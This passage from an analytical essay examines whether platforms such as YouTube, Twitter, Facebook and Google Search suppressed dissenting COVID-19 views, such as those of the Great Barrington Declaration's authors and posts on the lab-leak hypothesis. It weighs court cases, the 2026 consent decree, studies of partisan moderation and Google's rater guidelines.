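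### YouTube and the Florida round table

In April 2021 YouTube removed a recording of a public hearing at which Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, discussed the pandemic with the declaration's authors. DeSantis responded by holding another round table, about censorship by technology companies, where Bhattacharya asked for the evidence behind YouTube's decision and for a debate. Kulldorff said he knew junior scientists who kept quiet because they had seen how others treated the declaration's authors.

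YouTube's policy at the time barred claims about COVID-19 that contradicted health authorities. Like Twitter's rule, it treated posts differently depending on the position they took, so this removal fails the viewpoint test whether or not the rule was justified.

The recording also showed a government taking scientific advice. Florida's residents had reason to see what experts were telling their governor, especially if the advice was bad. Jonathan Howard, a neurologist who writes for the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, finds it absurd that the speakers complained about losing a video when they were helping to set policy for a state of 21.5 million people. Howard is probably right that the removal did the speakers little harm, but viewers still lost part of the public record.

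Removing one recording can't have changed the overall picture on YouTube much, because the authors made many other videos, some of which millions of people watched. Howard thinks the removal probably drew more attention to the recording. Any epistemic bias on YouTube would have come from the policy as a whole, through the many videos by less famous people that it also covered.

### Twitter's "Trends Blacklist"

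In December 2022 the journalist Bari Weiss reported that Twitter had put Bhattacharya's account on a "Trends Blacklist". Her report was part of the Twitter Files, a series of disclosures about how the company had moderated users under its previous owners. Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, supplied the internal document behind the report, according to RealClearWire's *The Plot to Silence a Fauci Critic* (2023).

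Soave (2022), in *Bari Weiss Twitter Files Reveal Systematic 'Blacklisting' of Disfavored Content*, explains that the entry kept Bhattacharya's tweets out of the trending topics section. Twitter had separate labels for other limits. A "search blacklist" kept the radio host Dan Bongino out of search results, and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had a "do not amplify" label.

The trends entry took away one way for Bhattacharya's tweets to reach people who didn't already follow the account. It did not delete the tweets or suspend the account, and by itself it did not hide the tweets from followers or remove them from search. It probably made no difference for most tweets, because most tweets never trend. It would have mattered when a tweet was spreading fast and might otherwise have reached a much larger audience.

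Twitter never told Bhattacharya about the limit, so most people would call this shadowbanning. The company had long insisted, "We do not shadow ban." Soave points out that the company seems to have used the term only for making someone's posts impossible to find, even on that person's own page. Twitter had publicly admitted that it suppressed tweets that "detract from the conversation", and had planned to start telling the people affected but never did.

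Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, wrote in an internal message published by Weiss that if exposure to misinformation directly causes harm, Twitter should reduce exposure, and that limiting how far posts spread is a good way to do so. This explains why Twitter had such tools, but not why it used one on Bhattacharya. For Kulldorff's tweet, by contrast, a moderator wrote in an email that the objection was to the claim itself.

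The well-known names in Weiss's report were conservatives or critics of pandemic restrictions, which suggests viewpoint bias, but Musk decided which documents to hand over and Weiss decided which accounts to write about. A proper test would need the complete lists and the tweets or complaints that led to each entry. Researchers could then check whether the lists also included users who exaggerated the dangers of the virus, or who broke the same rules while supporting lockdowns.

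The epistemic test gives an odd result here because a trending section is supposed to show what people are talking about, not what the evidence supports. Leaving out a dissenting professor may have brought the section slightly closer to expert opinion but made it a less accurate guide to what people were discussing.

### The case that this was suppression

Each of these acts was limited, and some have innocent explanations. The authors' supporters reply that the errors all hurt the same side. In six months, Google's results dropped the declaration, Reddit moderators deleted links to it, Facebook took down a page set up by scientists involved with it, Twitter restricted a tweet by one of the declaration's authors, and YouTube removed a video of all three authors. Twitter also limited Bhattacharya's account without saying so. Even if no single act proves bias, that pattern is hard to put down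 to chance.

Powerful officials were also hostile. In autumn 2020 Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious disease institute. Collins called the authors "fringe epidemiologists" and wanted a "quick and devastating published takedown" of the declaration's premises. In Britain, according to an account that RealClearWire cites, the political strategist Dominic Cummings wanted an aggressive press campaign against the people behind it. Bhattacharya told Reason that Facebook and Google took their lead from the officials, that reporters began asking why he wanted to "let the virus rip", and that racist attacks and death threats followed.

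Companies and moderators all looked to the same health agencies for guidance, so they could have made similar decisions without coordinating. Dissenters would still have been worse off everywhere at once, and an error by the agencies would have spread to every platform that relied on them.

Shir-Raz and colleagues interviewed thirteen doctors and scientists from seven countries about their experience of such treatment. Eleven had medical training, and each interview lasted about an hour and a half. Several interviewees had lost videos or accounts, and one was on a sixth Twitter account. Others described trouble outside social media. One had lost a professorship and a journal editorship, and another had faced three medical licence investigations, none of which led to punishment. A national health authority had written to a university asking it to examine one interviewee's conduct.

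The interviews show that a platform's decision may be only a small part of what happens to a dissenter. They can't show how common such treatment was, or whether dissent made it more likely. The researchers used Google to find well-known critics of pandemic policy, then asked for introductions to others, and they studied people who had experienced censorship or suppression. Suppose 1,000 doctors publicly opposed official policy, 1,000 supported it, and platforms removed posts by 100 of the opponents. If platforms also removed posts by 100 supporters, dissent made no difference, but if they removed posts by only five, dissent made removal 20 times as likely. Interviews with 13 of the censored opponents couldn't show which had happened.

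The interviews also give only one side of each story. Some interviewees supplied documents, but the study keeps interviewees anonymous, so readers can't check what they had posted or ask their employers why they were dismissed. Shir-Raz and colleagues acknowledge that their findings rest on subjective perspectives and that their method was unlikely to reach doctors who had stopped speaking out at the first sign of danger. The sample leaves out dissenters who faced no suppression and may also leave out those most affected by it.

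Martin (2025) argues more broadly in *Covid cover-up* that authorities used four methods against unwelcome views. Flooding means repeating the official message so often that people hardly notice others. Ignoring means not funding research on an alternative, or not mentioning the results. Censoring means actively removing material, and attacking means trying to discredit or punish dissenters. The methods work together, so authorities may not need to censor a view that flooding and ignoring have already made invisible. Martin gives the example of exercise, which some studies linked to milder COVID-19. In Martin's view, authorities hardly mentioned it as protection.

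Martin assumes that officials were probably sincere, says that dissenting views are often wrong, and admits that there is much better evidence of censorship on social media than in newspapers, where a rejected article usually leaves no public trace. But flooding and ignoring are not enough to distinguish suppression from ordinary agreement. Whenever most experts are confident of something, they repeat it often and spend little time on the alternatives, whether those alternatives are good or bad.

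Martin's article is also not fully independent of the interview study, because Martin co-wrote that study and cites it as evidence. The article's claim that Google manipulated its search results relies on an earlier piece by Martin and one by Joseph Mercola, whom YouTube had banned.

### The critics' reply

Howard's main reply is that the authors had many public platforms and access to senior politicians. They appeared on television and popular podcasts, wrote for large newspapers and testified before Congress. They also held a round table at the White House, and Gupta met Boris Johnson, the British prime minister. Howard questions how people with that much access can claim that anyone silenced them. In a later Science-Based Medicine article, he cites Bhattacharya's appointment as director of the NIH as further evidence against the claim of censorship.

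Howard also thinks that Shir-Raz and colleagues treat criticism as silencing. This is a good answer to their complaint about Collins's email, which they describe as an instruction to discredit the declaration and disparage its authors. Collins asked for a published rebuttal of the declaration's premises, which is a normal part of scientific debate. But his insult and his position make the email less innocent, because scientists who depended on NIH grants could easily conclude that supporting the declaration would be unwise.

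The authors' fame is a weaker answer to the complaints about platforms. It shows that any attempt to silence them failed, but a company can restrict a post for the view it expresses even if its writer is on television that night. The authors were also senior professors with unusual access to politicians, so their success is little evidence of how a junior researcher with the same view and only a Twitter account would have fared. Howard accepts that some people were silenced and that we don't know who they are because of it. Kulldorff made much the same point about junior scientists.

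Howard's examples of real silencing include Nancy Messonnier and Rick Bright, two US officials who Howard says were punished by the Trump administration for accurately describing the danger of the virus. Pressure on experts during the pandemic did not come only from people who favoured lockdowns. Accusations of censorship can also discourage speech. Howard describes a journalist who dropped an article about doctors who had played down the virus, partly because an online mob accused her of harassing them.

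Another reply is that the companies had a right to moderate. Science-Based Medicine's *Science works best when we have an open debate* argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the US government, also protects private companies when they decide what to carry. This may settle whether the companies acted lawfully, but not whether their decisions were biased or whether the government had pressured them.

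### Murthy v. Missouri and the 2026 consent decree

Missouri and Louisiana sued federal officials in 2022, alleging that the officials had pressured platforms into censoring posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff were among the individuals who joined the suit. A federal judge in Louisiana issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. An appeals court reduced the number of officials it covered but upheld much of it, agreeing that the officials' "unrelenting pressure" had probably suppressed millions of lawful posts.

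In Murthy v. Missouri (2024) the Supreme Court reversed the injunction without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. It ruled on standing, which requires people who sue to show that the defendant has harmed them or is about to, and that a court order would help. Platforms had their own reasons for restricting posts about COVID-19 and might have done so without any pressure. The majority held that no plaintiff had shown a substantial risk of future harm traceable to a government defendant. This holding is narrower than Howard's claim that Bhattacharya lost because he couldn't show that he "had been harmed in any way".

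The case then returned to Louisiana, where the judge let the plaintiffs look for better evidence of standing. They were still looking in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and signed an order accusing the Biden administration of censoring Americans through social media companies. Bhattacharya left the suit that April because the NIH, which he now led, was one of the defendants. Kulldorff left in March 2026 after taking a post in the health department.

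Later that month, the remaining parties agreed to settle. The *Consent Decree* from the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana lasts ten years and binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These agencies may not threaten social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them remove or demote lawful posts, and they may not dictate or veto moderation decisions. They can still send companies information and say publicly that a post is wrong. If an agency breaks the terms, the court can do little more than order it to withdraw the offending statement and declare that statement void.

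The decree is weak evidence that the original accusations were true. It states that it is not an admission of any fact or legal claim, and the government's lawyers negotiated it under a president who had already endorsed the plaintiffs' account. The findings of the two lower courts are stronger evidence because the government contested them, though those courts ruled before a full trial. Editors at the Washington Post welcomed the decree as an example for future plaintiffs, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

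The agreement would also have done little for the declaration. It applies to Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, but not to Google Search or Reddit, the first two places where supporters said the declaration had disappeared. That was in October 2020, more than three months before the Biden administration took office. Even on the five platforms, the agreement protects only the plaintiffs' posts. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff had withdrawn by then and Gupta was not a plaintiff, so it doesn't cover posts by the declaration's authors.

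## Rules tied to official health advice: Facebook on the lab leak and YouTube on COVID-19

Twitter and YouTube restricted posts by the people who wrote the declaration under rules against contradicting health authorities. Such rules let a company moderate medical claims without judging the evidence itself, but they also make it repeat the authorities' mistakes and enforce their guesses as if they were findings. In 2021, for example, Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, then dropped the ban three and a half months later.

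### From official advice to a deleted post

Moderators can't review the medical literature for every post, so companies turn official advice into rules that staff and software can apply quickly. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), written from inside Facebook, describes two ways the company did this. The first was a list of claims it would remove, which early in the pandemic covered those that could lead to "imminent physical harm", such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. Facebook later added to the list after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies.

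For false claims that weren't on the list, Facebook relied on more than 60 outside fact-checking organisations. When one rated a post false, Facebook added a warning, showed the post to fewer people and used software to look for copies. In March 2020, about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on about 40 million posts, or roughly 10,000 posts per article. Fact-checkers probably couldn't keep up with a rumour without this software, but it would apply a mistaken rating just as widely.

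Both companies also penalized repeat violations. Facebook could remove accounts, pages and groups that kept sharing listed claims, and it made the administrators of some groups approve every post. YouTube normally gave a warning before issuing strikes. If a channel got three strikes in 90 days, YouTube removed everything on it, including videos on other subjects. Someone with two strikes therefore had good reason to avoid the topic, even if they thought YouTube's rule allowed what they wanted to say.

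### Facebook's ban on "man-made"

On 8 February 2021, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to its list of banned claims. The same update banned claims that vaccines cause autism, that they don't prevent disease, and that catching a disease is safer than being vaccinated against it. That day, Michigan Public (2021) carried a report that itself described posts about a man-made virus as false.

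Most published expert opinion supported the same view. In March 2020, "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", an article by five scientists in the journal *Nature Medicine*, argued that the virus's genome showed no sign of deliberate manipulation. The article was influential, and the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), which rejects its conclusion, complains that public health officials used it repeatedly. The day after Facebook's announcement, an international team that the WHO had sent to Wuhan called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely.

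But nobody had found the animal that passed the virus to people, and the evidence against an accident was weaker than the evidence against engineering. A genome can contain clues about whether someone altered a virus, but it is much less useful for determining whether a natural virus, collected from bats and stored in a laboratory, infected a worker there. Determining that would take laboratory records and staff medical data. Within days of the team's statement, the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open.

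Facebook lifted the ban on 26 May 2021, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and consultation with public health experts. It did not point to any new finding about the virus, but scientists and the president were now taking the possibility of a lab leak seriously. Eighteen scientists had written in *Science* on 14 May that an accidental release and a natural origin were both still viable. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) connects the reversal with President Biden's announcement that he had ordered aides to find out where the virus came from. That order made it hard for Facebook to keep deleting posts about one of the possibilities he wanted investigated.

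It is less clear whether the ban also covered posts about an accidental leak. A natural virus that escaped from a freezer isn't man-made, so under Facebook's wording, a post suggesting such an escape should have stayed up. News agencies' descriptions of the rule differed. The Associated Press (2021) wrote that Facebook had banned the claim that the virus "was created in a Chinese lab", which is close to the company's text. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) said the policy covered posts suggesting that the virus "emerged from a laboratory", which would include an accidental leak.

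If journalists could read the rule that broadly, moderators might have too, especially with a post that said only that the virus "came from the Wuhan lab". Users who had heard AFP's version might not have posted at all. Fact-checkers could still rate claims that weren't on the list, so Facebook could have labelled and demoted posts about an accident without applying the ban. Facebook doesn't seem to have published the removed posts or a count of them, so nobody outside the company can say how often any of this happened.

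### The origins question in 2025 and 2026

The origin of the virus is still disputed. In June 2025 the WHO's scientific advisory group on new pathogens reported that the weight of the available evidence favoured spread from animals. The group couldn't rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied the information the group had requested about early cases, market animals and the Wuhan laboratories.

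US intelligence agencies have disagreed for years about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA favored a research-related origin, but with low confidence. The White House has gone much further, calling a lab leak the "true origins" of COVID-19 in the full title of its page on the subject.

In 2026 the public argument was largely about Anthony Fauci. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released declassified documents in June. According to IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026), she said they showed that Fauci had influenced intelligence assessments and later denied such contacts under oath. In July the White House accused Fauci of pushing a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, as Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate, accuses Fauci of pushing "preferred narrative*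 (2026) reports. The release of Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the debate again that month, according to Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*

If these accusations are true, official bodies agreed with each other partly because one man had spoken to several of them. That wouldn't show where the virus came from, but it matters to any company that treats official agreement as proof. A platform that tied a rule like Facebook's to the US government's position on the virus's origin would now have to delete posts arguing for an animal origin, the explanation that the WHO's advisers consider better supported.

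### YouTube's medical rules

YouTube started removing COVID-19 videos in February 2020 and had taken down about 200,000 by that October. Its rules forbade contradicting the WHO or local health authorities on how the disease is treated, prevented, diagnosed or transmitted. It extended the rules to claims about COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020 and to claims about other approved vaccines in late 2021.

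YouTube kept its COVID-19 rules far longer than Facebook kept its ban on claims that the virus was man-made. They ended in December 2024, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. By then, many of the channels removed under them had been gone for years. COVID-19 now comes under YouTube's general policy on medical misinformation, which leaves more room to discuss treatments, according to Cheddar's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation*.

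On 23 September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, offered creators a chance to return to the platform if they had been banned for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 or election rules that YouTube had since retired. An Alphabet lawyer made the offer in a letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, which had subpoenaed the company.

The lawyer's statements about the Biden administration drew most of the attention. The lawyer wrote that senior officials had "conducted repeated and sustained outreach" and "pressed" Alphabet about COVID-19 content that did not violate its policies, and that they had "created a political atmosphere that sought to influence the actions of platforms". First Liberty (2026), a conservative legal group, later quoted the passage about the political atmosphere to state attorneys general as an admission. *‘UNACCEPTABLE’: Google Blasts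 Biden Admin Speech Policies* (Caldwell, 2025) adds that the company warned of threats to free expression from foreign regulators.

Alphabet's lawyer also conceded that the company's reliance on health authorities, though "well-intentioned", should never have come "at the expense of public debate", in a passage quoted in The Carl Jackson Show's *Google says Biden admin 'pressed' it to censor some COVID-19 content*. This criticism of the whole approach would apply even if no official had ever contacted the company.

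### How critics read the letter

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Biden and his aides had "forced" Alphabet to remove content, but the quoted passages don't show that. Officials can press a company about a video without getting it removed, and Alphabet presumably refused some requests, since it says it "consistently fought against" attempts to dictate its moderation.

Critics on the other side thought the pressure had come from the Trump administration. Tubefilter's *YouTube is fine with creators spreading misinformation, actually* (2025) called YouTube the latest platform to "capitulate". Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on Jordan's committee, compared the letter to "a coerced confession" in a reply to YouTube's chief executive. According to Raskin, none of the 20 Alphabet employees the committee interviewed described coercion or undue pressure from the Biden administration. He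 added that they faced criminal penalties for lying, whereas the lawyer's letter was unsworn. Days after sending the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account.

The testimony is less decisive than Raskin makes it sound. One vice-president answered several questions about coercion and threats with "Not that I can recall". People can also be pressed repeatedly without feeling coerced, so both accounts could be accurate. Still, the employees' denials are more believable because several of the interviews Raskin quotes took place in May and June 2025, when Trump was president and blaming Biden would have been easy.

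Raskin's strongest point is about dates. Trump was president when YouTube began removing videos, when it passed 200,000 removals and when it first added vaccine claims to its rules, so Biden's officials can't have caused any of that. They might have influenced later enforcement or the change in late 2021, though an executive who worked on enforcing the rules did not recall making that change because of pressure. The documents Alphabet gave the committee might settle the matter, which the courts haven't done because Murthy v. Missouri was decided on standing.

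YouTube planned to readmit banned creators through a limited pilot, according to Particle.news' *YouTube Offers Path Back for Creators Banned*, and began taking applications in October 2025. Android Authority (2025) condemned this as a way back for some of the worst voices on the platform. Returning creators start a new channel, so they don't get their old subscribers back. YouTube doesn't appear to have said how many have returned. Dan Bongino, one of the best-known people it had banned, was deputy director of the FBI when Alphabet made the offer.

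### Why a neutral rule can hit one side harder

Jordan and other Republicans see the COVID-19 removals as part of a wider bias against conservatives. The best-known evidence on this comes from Mosleh and colleagues, who found that Twitter suspended pro-Trump accounts 4.4 times as often as pro-Biden ones. They drew 9,000 accounts from a pool of 100,000 that had used election hashtags in October 2020. They recorded which news sites each account linked to in the month before the election, and checked nine months later which ones Twitter had suspended.

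The result could depend on who decides which sites are low-quality. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites, 20 each from mainstream, highly partisan and fake news outlets. Because conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the same sites. Both sets of ratings produced the fourfold gap in links to low-quality sites. In *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), a collection of experts' replies, David Rand, one of the researchers, says the pattern held even when only conservatives rated the sites. In the team's simulations, a politically neutral rule still suspended many more of the pro-Trump accounts.

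A strike system can greatly widen such a gap. Suppose accounts in one camp break a rule an average of 0.5 times in three months and accounts in the other break it an average of two times. Suppose also that violations occur at random and the company catches all of them. The table shows how many accounts each camp would lose, depending on how many strikes it takes to lose an account.

| Strikes before suspension | Camp averaging 0.5 violations | Camp averaging 2 violations | Ratio |
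|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 86% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 9% | 59% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 32% | 22 |

The camps' conduct differs fourfold in every row. Someone who saw only the last row might think the company was persecuting the second camp. Twitter's suspensions differed by about as much as the sharing of low-quality links did, but that match doesn't show that its rule was fair because, by the same arithmetic, a fair rule needn't produce matching ratios.

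It is also unclear whether low-quality links led to the suspensions. During the study's nine months, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Mosleh accepts that the analysis doesn't rule out bias by the platforms, and Rand adds that the people studied weren't representative of Americans.

The usual objection is that if the people who classify misinformation lean left, moderation that follows their classification will look unbiased when it isn't. Reason raises this in covering the study, and Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University explain it in Jackson's collection. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left. Mosleh's use of balanced raters answers much of this objection. So does the Community Notes data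 that Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, because a note needs support from raters who usually disagree. They found that 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones were flagged as misleading, and found no meaningful surplus of Republicans on X to explain the difference.

*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* found that conservatives shared lower-quality news on each of seven platforms, so the pattern isn't confined to one company's users either.

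But these answers work better for politics than for contested science. Mosleh's raters judged whether a news site was trustworthy, not whether each article was accurate. In the spring of 2021, a link to a tabloid story about a laboratory accident would have counted as low-quality news if the raters distrusted the tabloid, even though scientists were about to defend the same hypothesis in Science.

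### The NYU report

In the same month that Facebook banned posts claiming COVID-19 was man-made, Barrett and Sims (2021) called the claim of anti-conservative bias "a form of disinformation" in *False Accusation*, a report from New York University's business school. They pointed out that conservatives were thriving on Facebook. In the last two months of the 2020 campaign, Trump's page received 87% of the 307 million likes, comments and shares for the two main candidates. Fox News, Breitbart and The Daily Caller together drew more interactions that year than the seven mainstream outlets in the top ten.

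Those numbers show that nobody had silenced conservatives, but prominence doesn't rule out unequal treatment, and it didn't for the declaration's authors either. To detect bias, Barrett and Sims would have needed to know how many interactions the pages would have had under even-handed moderation.

Their better evidence concerns particular decisions. They cite an NBC News report, based on leaked documents, that Facebook staff had deleted strikes against conservative pages for fear of a backlash. They also describe an executive who persuaded the company to leave up many pages that had spread false news, because removing them would mostly have affected the right. If those reports are accurate, Facebook was sometimes biased in conservatives' favour. But it could still have been harsh towards unknown users while being lenient towards a few famous pages, and the report has no data on those users.

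Barrett and Sims also admit that no empirical study "definitively" assesses the claim of bias. That justifies calling the claim unproven, but "disinformation" is too strong a word for an accusation that nobody had the data to test. They seem to recognise the lack of data, since they ask platforms to tell researchers what they removed, under which rule, and how any appeal ended.

### Sanctions over vaccines

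David Broniatowski of George Washington University and colleagues have more direct evidence on health claims, which he summarises for Jackson. They found that Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. Broniatowski blames flawed enforcement rather than political bias.

A rule against false claims about vaccines should mainly affect people who oppose them, so some gap in removal rates was inevitable, but it was surprisingly small. Facebook removed sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine accounts. Some of the pro-vaccine accounts may have broken unrelated rules, such as the one against spam. Facebook may have removed others for repeating a false claim in order to rebut it, since software could easily miss the rebuttal.

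Vaccine dissent was still easy to find on Twitter. Alexandros Efstratiou of the University of Washington tells Jackson that he and colleagues compared COVID-19 research papers with the papers shared there before Elon Musk made major changes. Users shared papers critical of the vaccines ten times as often as their share of the literature would justify, so the two sides looked about equally strong. Counting papers is only a rough measure of expert opinion, but the epistemic bias seems to have favoured dissenters while Twitter was restricting some of their posts.

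### What removal achieved and what it cost

Platforms have published little about whether their rules worked. Facebook reported in April 2020 that people who saw a warning label did not go on to view the post 95% of the time. But it gave no figure for posts without labels, and people scroll past most of what they see anyway. The 95% figure also doesn't measure the effect of removing posts.

The most encouraging result comes from politics. *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* (Danelski, 2024) reports that after Twitter's mass ban in January 2021, people who stayed on the site also posted less misinformation. The Capitol riot and the change of president may have altered what people wanted to post, so it is hard to attribute the whole decline to the ban.

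Broniatowski found that Twitter's rules reduced posts from one prominent group of vaccine sceptics, but that posts from other sceptical groups then increased and spread further. He also found that moderation drove people towards more misleading and more politically polarised sources, the opposite of what the companies intended. None of these studies measured whether more people got vaccinated or fewer died, which was the rules' purpose.

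Because the benefits are this uncertain, the case for banning a claim depends a lot on how likely it is to be right and how much harm it does if it is wrong. Facebook's February 2021 list included claims that differed greatly on both counts. Many large studies contradict the claim that vaccines cause autism, and a parent who believes it may leave a child unprotected. The claim that "It's safer to get the disease than to get the vaccine" was dangerous advice about COVID-19 for a 75-year-old, but it was much closer to an open question for a healthy child, which was roughly Kulldorff's point.

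Facebook had the weakest case for removing the claim that the virus was man-made. Experts had good grounds for doubting it, but the investigation had barely begun, and believing the claim doesn't directly lead anyone to do something dangerous. It may have encouraged hostility towards Chinese people or distrust of scientists, but Facebook's original standard of imminent physical harm would not have covered it.

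Specialists still reopened the question while the ban was in force, in the letter in Science. But the ban harmed ordinary users, and it probably reduced trust. People who know that a site deletes a claim can't take the lack of good arguments for it there as evidence that none exist, and they may wonder what else is missing. After May 2021, anyone who doubted Facebook's statement that a vaccine claim was "debunked" could point to another claim on the same list that Facebook had described the same way.

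A label would have been easier to undo than a deletion, because Facebook could have taken it off. When Facebook lifted the ban, it said it would "no longer remove" the claim, but it did not mention restoring the posts it had already deleted.

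## Google Search: ranking health pages by expert consensus

Facebook and YouTube enforced their COVID-19 rules mostly by deleting posts and videos. Google leaves most dissenting pages in its search results but tries to rank them below pages that agree with medical experts. Google applies this preference to far more subjects than the pandemic rules covered.

Google ranks pages with software rather than by hand. About 16,000 contractors, called search quality raters, help its staff check the results. Google instructs these raters in writing to favour expert consensus on health and similar subjects.

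### What Google tells its raters

Google's instructions to raters are public, in a 182-page manual called *General Guidelines* (2025). This was still the current edition in October 2026, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Raters give two scores. Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest, measures how well a page achieves its purpose and how far readers can trust it, whatever they searched for. Needs Met, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, measures how useful the page is for a particular search.

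Google sets its highest standards for pages on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could seriously affect people's health, money or safety, or the welfare of society. Several parts of the scoring depend on expert consensus.

| Type of page | Google's instruction to raters |
|---|---|
| Health advice that contradicts well-established consensus and could cause serious harm | Rate it Lowest |
| Informational page with high-quality content | It must be "accurate and consistent with well-established expert consensus when such consensus exists" |
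| Medical or scientific page rated Highly Meets, usually the top Needs Met score | It must represent the consensus "unless the user is clearly seeking an alternative viewpoint" |
| Claims that are reasonably debatable, with no single established answer | Don't treat them as harmfully misleading |

Google's example for the first row is the claim that lemons cure cancer, and its example for the last row is arguments about which healthcare systems work best. It also tells raters that a one-sided or polarising page doesn't necessarily deserve the Lowest score.

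These instructions treat pages differently depending on the position they take, so they fail the test for viewpoint bias, as YouTube's rule did. But they are narrower than YouTube's rule, because they refer to agreement among experts rather than a health agency's advice, and they make an exception for open disputes. A dissenter's credentials don't protect a page from a low rating, because Google tells raters to give harmfully misleading pages the Lowest score even when the source seems expert or official.

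Much therefore depends on whether raters, who aren't specialists, can tell an open dispute from a settled finding. If they are unsure, Google tells them to find trustworthy sources and look for the consensus of experts, as far as time allows. In February 2021, a rater checking a page about a lab leak could easily have concluded that the question was settled. Raters probably do much of this checking with a search engine, so earlier rankings can influence the judgments that Google uses to improve later ones.

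A page's rating also depends on the wording of the search. Raters should rate a page promoting lemons as a cancer cure as Fails to Meet for "can lemons cure cancer", but as Fully Meets if someone types the website's name, because Google wants them to respect a clear wish to visit a particular site. Under this rule, the Great Barrington Declaration's own page should come first in a search for its name.

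Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Quality Raters Guidelines Updated With Conspiracy Theories & Non-English Results* quotes a similarly worded exception for alternative viewpoints from an earlier edition. The exception would cover a search for "arguments against statins", but probably not "are statins safe after 75", so it mostly helps people who already know that a dissenting view exists. Even for those searches, Google rules out a Highly Meets rating for untrustworthy or inaccurate pages, so a carefully sourced critique of statins could benefit, but the lemon page would not.

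### From a rating to a ranking

No single rating moves a page up or down. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short overview of the process, explains that people could never rate every page on the web. Google also concedes that its software often can't tell from a page's words or images whether something is incorrect, so the software relies on signals, measurable clues to quality such as how many good pages link to a page.

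Suppose engineers propose giving more weight to links from hospitals and medical schools. They would take a few hundred health searches and show raters two lists of results for each, one with the change and one without. Raters following the manual would tend to prefer the list with fewer pages that contradict medical consensus. The engineers might then try the change on at most 0.1% of users, and other staff would review the data before approving a launch.

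Once launched, the change would lower the ranking of every page with few such links, including pages no rater had seen. Some would be quack sites, but others might be accurate pages by researchers without a well-known institution behind them, or pages that agree with the consensus but have no links from anyone. The change could therefore lower pages with dissenting views even if the software had no way to identify those views.

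Google ran 719,326 search quality tests in 2023, along with 124,942 side-by-side comparisons and 16,871 experiments on live traffic, and launched 4,781 changes, according to Rijo. Google also uses the ratings to give its systems examples of good and bad results, and Rijo reports that court records confirm that ranking systems learn from rating data. A preference written into the manual can therefore affect rankings both through the changes Google chooses to launch and through training.

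In May 2026 Google's John Mueller said that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) replies that they do describe the pages Google wants to rank. These statements can both be true, since the guidelines set a target that the software only approximates. In July 2018 Google rewrote much of the guidelines around expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Weeks later, an update to the ranking software sharply changed where health and medical sites ranked. The timing is consistent with the two changes having a common aim, but it doesn't prove that the rewrite caused the update.

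Google is unlikely to notice if this process wrongly ranks one dissenting site too low. It combines ratings into an information satisfaction score from 0 to 100. A Google vice-president testified in 2023 that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. If a site mattered a thousandth as much to searchers as Wikipedia does, losing it would lower the score by roughly 0.0005 points. If the consensus itself were wrong, raters would count the site's disappearance as an improvement.

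### Removal, lower ranking and exclusion from features

A page that Google has removed from its index, the store of pages it can search, won't appear for any search. Google told Congress that it rarely removes links. A low-ranked page stays in the index, and a reader can usually find it by searching for its exact title. But few people who type a general question will scroll down far enough to see it, so for a dissenter who wants new readers, a low rank may be little better in practice than removal.

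Google can also keep phrases out of autocomplete, which suggests searches as a person types, and pages out of featured snippets, which are boxes that quote one page above the ordinary links. People can still type an excluded phrase in full, but fewer will think of it. A page that can't supply the snippet can still be the first link below it. Google is stricter about snippets than about links, and its published policy rules out snippets that contradict expert consensus on medical and scientific questions. This seems reasonable, because a snippet looks like Google's own answer, while a link is one of several choices.

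An episode from July 2020 shows how easily people can confuse these actions. At a press conference in Washington, a group called America's Frontline Doctors promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19, although a large British trial had already found that it did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube took down recordings of the event, and the company hosting the group's website took it offline. Someone who then searched Google for the video or the site would have had trouble finding either, even if Google Search had done nothing. Google's statement about removing links covers its search engine but not YouTube, which Google owns and which removed the video under its own COVID-19 rules.

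### What audits have found

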